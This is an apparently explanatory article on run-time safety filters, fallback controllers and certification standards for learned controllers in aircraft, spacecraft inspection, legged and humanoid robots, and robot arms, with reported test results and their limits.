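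u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_fallback, where λ = exp(−β·max(0, h)).

The designer chooses β. If β is 1, the fallback gets 5% of the weight at a margin of 3, 50% at a margin of 0.7 and all of it at zero.

Because the blend averages two commands, it can be worse than either, for instance if the pilot turns right and the fallback turns left. But as the aircraft nears the boundary, h shrinks and the fallback's weight grows, until the fallback has full control while the turn can still succeed. This relies on a model that represents the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind.

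Singletary and colleagues report that the filter succeeded at all 14 test points over five flights in which pilots tried to break the limits. In the g-force test, the filter limited commands to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went slightly outside that range. The model doesn't include this overshoot, so an engineer would have to set the commanded limits a fraction of a g inside the true ones.

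In these flights, the guardrails supervised a human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a similar filter with an RL-trained controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The aircraft's most recent tests, in April 2026, included new safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits and an agent that intercepted a target using infrared data. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no measurements for either.

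Another test shows that frequent interventions can leave a task unfinished. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), a neural network trained without safety constraints controlled a simulated vehicle that had to inspect every side of a spacecraft. A run-time check kept the vehicle safe but often slowed it down, which left some points uninspected. A real quadrotor reproduced the simulated path, which showed that a drone could follow it but not that the check would work on a spacecraft.

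### Why these systems were easier to protect

Water temperatures in a cooling system respond over minutes, so a bad setting can do only limited harm before the next decision. Aircraft respond much faster, but engineers have accurate models of flight, and Guardrails needed only eight state variables.

Cooling plants and the X-62A also had a fallback before RL was introduced. Trane's controller already ran the buildings, and test pilots had relied on the safety trips for more than two decades, so nobody had to design and verify a new fallback for the learned policy. Google restricted the operating range, and the Air Force flew with a safety pilot who could take over. These conditions made the systems safer, but they also limit what the results show, because a policy that works inside 200 well-tested limits might be dangerous without them.

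### When switching off means falling

A humanoid robot lacks most of these advantages. The Unitree G1, a common research model, has 29 joints, whose angles and speeds alone make 58 variables. A reachability grid with just two values per variable would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ points. Contact makes the calculation harder because the forces on the robot change abruptly when a foot lands, so a linear approximation that was accurate before the step may be useless after it. Engineers can therefore verify only small regions, if any, and a tiny verified region can stop the policy from ever acting, as it did for the simulated one-legged Hopper.

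*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) protects a four-legged robot without needing a verified region, using a filter that changes where the robot plans to put its feet. The filter simulates the next five footsteps and, if it predicts a collision, tests hundreds of alternative sequences in a full physics simulator. The learned walking policy is unchanged and makes 50 decisions a second, but the filter updates its plan only three times a second, so an obstacle moving at 1 m/s travels 33 cm between updates.

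In simulated clutter, the filter reduced contact with obstacles to about 30 time steps per episode, less than with either of two filters based on simplified models. Shirwatkar and colleagues also report substantial reductions on a real robot. The filter penalises collisions but does not rule them out, and it requires the position and shape of every obstacle in advance.

An emergency stop is a greater problem for a humanoid, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to bring the G1 to a stable stand, along with two networks that predict whether this is still possible. One estimates the probability of a successful stop, and the other approximates a Hamilton-Jacobi value based on the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks indicate that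 it is possible for several states in a row. Otherwise, its joints go into damping, which resists motion but does not hold the robot up.

The stop policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated runs that began from recorded human movements. The check wrongly approved 3.89% of the states in which stopping would fail, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If these figures come from the same runs, the check must also have rejected about a third of the states from which the robot could have stopped, and in those cases the safety system itself would probably cause a fall.

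In simulation, Long and colleagues also triggered stops near the most dangerous moment of 59 movements, including running and dancing, ten times each. Movements with low danger estimates failed in 9 of 510 trials, and those with the highest estimates failed in all 30. The estimate could help an operator decide which movements to forbid in advance. They tried only five of the movements on the real robot, which is enough to check for obvious faults in the simulation but too few to measure a failure rate.

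Other researchers accept that falls will happen and try to make them less harmful. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a fall predictor with a learned policy that protects the robot on the way down. It reports peak contact forces 68.3% lower than in unprotected falls. In *HiFAR* (2025), a real humanoid stood up again in all 40 trials, 20 from its back and 20 from its front. Both results are useful for protecting the robot, but neither measures the danger to a person nearby.

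*FAITH* (October 2026) describes a learned safety filter for the G1 robot. The policy trains through the filter, so it can optimize reward alone. When no safe action seems to exist, the filter chooses the action with the lowest predicted peak harm, which is more useful than reporting that the problem has no solution. The hardware demonstrations used boxes to represent the area the robot had to protect. They produced no safety statistics, and the paper claims no formal guarantee.

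Wheeled robots are easier to keep safe, because most of them can stop. Elnagdi (2026), in *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, used predictive shields to prevent collisions within teams of robots, during training and on physical machines. Fixed shields made the robots too cautious, so Elnagdi trained a second policy to adjust the shield's settings as conditions changed. This also made the shield's optimisation fail less often. But a test of one setting doesn't cover the others, so engineers would have to verify every setting the second policy can choose.

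The table compares the evidence for each fallback with the results on hardware.

| System | Fallback | Evidence that the fallback works | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cooling | Existing rule-based controller | It already ran the plants | 9% and 13% less energy |
| X-62A agents | Automatic stabilisation, then a pilot | Use since the late 1990s | No pilot takeovers before the dogfights |
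| Guardrails | Level turn | Proof for a simplified model, and simulations | 14 of 14 test points, with small g-force overshoots |
| Humanoid stop | Learned stop policy, or damping | 179,650 simulated stops | Five movements tried |

### Working near people

A robot arm has to touch things, so its constraints have to limit force rather than forbid contact. The acceptable force depends on what the arm is touching. A push that seats a plug in its socket could injure an eye. The right response also depends on what a person intends, which no sensor measures. Someone who reaches towards the gripper may want to take the object or may be reaching past it for something else.

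Even avoiding a fixed wall is difficult for a learned safeguard. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) tests one on a simulated arm that has to move an object over a wall. The safeguard makes small corrections when the estimated risk is moderate and hands control to a learned recovery policy when the risk is high. It raised the number of collision-free runs from 9 to 130 out of 150, but the remaining 13% of runs still had a collision, a rate that would be unacceptable if the obstacle were a person.

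### What the standards certify

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes how to limit the behaviour of an aircraft system that contains a function too complex to verify by conventional means. A monitor detects when the system is approaching a limit and switches to a recovery function when necessary. Engineers have to assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, but they can leave the complex function unverified, so a learned policy can fly without being certified itself.

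*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft back into formation. A run-time filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a set area. The aircraft's safety trips can switch off both the network and the filter, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. The plan also includes testing the filter with a scripted controller in place of the network. This is sensible because a good policy may rarely trigger the filter, whereas a script can be written to approach the limits.

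ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It also concentrates on safety functions outside the program that moves the robot, such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force. These functions work well for an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes can hold it still without power, but a humanoid collapses when it loses power. A separate standard for robots that must balance actively, ISO 25785-1, was still in development in 2025.

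Such a standard cannot simply copy the aviation approach, because the protective parts of these humanoids are also learned. The stop policy, the networks that estimate whether stopping is possible, the fall predictor and FAITH's filter all lack a proof that they will work. Developers therefore have to rely on testing, and showing that falls are rare would take thousands of successful stops on the real robot in conditions that represent its actual work.
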